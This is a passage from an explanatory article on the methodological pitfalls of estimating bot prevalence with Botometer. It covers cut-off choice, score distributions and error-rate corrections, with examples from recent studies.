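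Botometer's developers recommend labelling accounts too, in both *Botometer 101* and a 2023 chapter, *Social Bots: Detection and Challenges*. For researchers who can't, they suggest comparing the distribution of scores with that of a suitable baseline, or repeating the analysis with several cut-offs. *Botometer 101* demonstrates this on 2,000 tweets for each of two cryptocurrencies and for Apple's stock. With a cut-off of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets. With 0.7, they posted a larger share of the Apple tweets, because the cryptocurrency scores clustered around 0.6 and more of the Apple scores were near 1.

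Trying several cut-offs shows whether a bot count depends on the cut-off, but a stable count can still be wrong if the detector misses the same bots at every cut-off. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against relying on score distributions, because their samples had differently shaped distributions even when the proportion of bots was the same. They recommend hand-labelling a random sample stratified by language and topic, scoring accounts repeatedly, and publishing the account IDs. Repeated scoring has since become harder, because Botometer X returns archived scores.

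### Recent practice

Some researchers acknowledge the problem but use the detector anyway. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a 2022 study of the COVID-19 pandemic, notes that Botometer's scores are imprecise for estimating the number of bots, but still uses a cut-off of 0.5.

*The Niche Connectivity Paradox* (2025), a study of vaccine hesitancy, used version 4 to remove bots from its data. It set the cut-off at 0.5 because the scores fell into two groups with a natural break there. But according to *Botometer 101*, version 4 produces two groups because it takes its score from the most confident classifier. The break is therefore not evidence that the accounts themselves divide neatly into bots and people. Removing flagged accounts can also do little to reduce the share of bots. With the error rates from the politician's bots, the share would fall only from 10% to 8.7%, and 8.2%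 of the people would be removed as well.

*Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026), a study of investors' sentiment on social media, takes its bot figures from outside sources, including Twitter's 5%, and warns that detection is prone to substantial error. This is more candid, but the figures describe Twitter in general rather than the accounts that discuss investments.

Developers of new detectors now sometimes publish the error rates needed to correct a bot count. Katyal reports that his classifier wrongly flagged 14 of 416 people (3.4%) and missed 37 of 314 bots (11.8%). But these rates come from held-out accounts in the same corpus as the training data. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of people in a different discussion that had no bots, a correction using the published rates would still estimate that about 8% of the accounts were bots.

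Researchers in neighbouring fields handle uncertainty more carefully. *AuAu* (2026), which tests language models for authoritarian leanings, corrects its counts with the same formula and resamples its labelled data so that its margin of error includes uncertainty about the error rates. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, also account for disagreement between annotators and the choice of keywords used to collect posts. They found that keyword choice could add more uncertainty than the baseline variation. Studies of bots in a debate usually collect posts by keyword too, but rarely report a margin of error for that choice.

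*When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) avoids this problem by analysing logs of what people asked Botometer to check, an analysis that doesn't depend on whether the scores were right.
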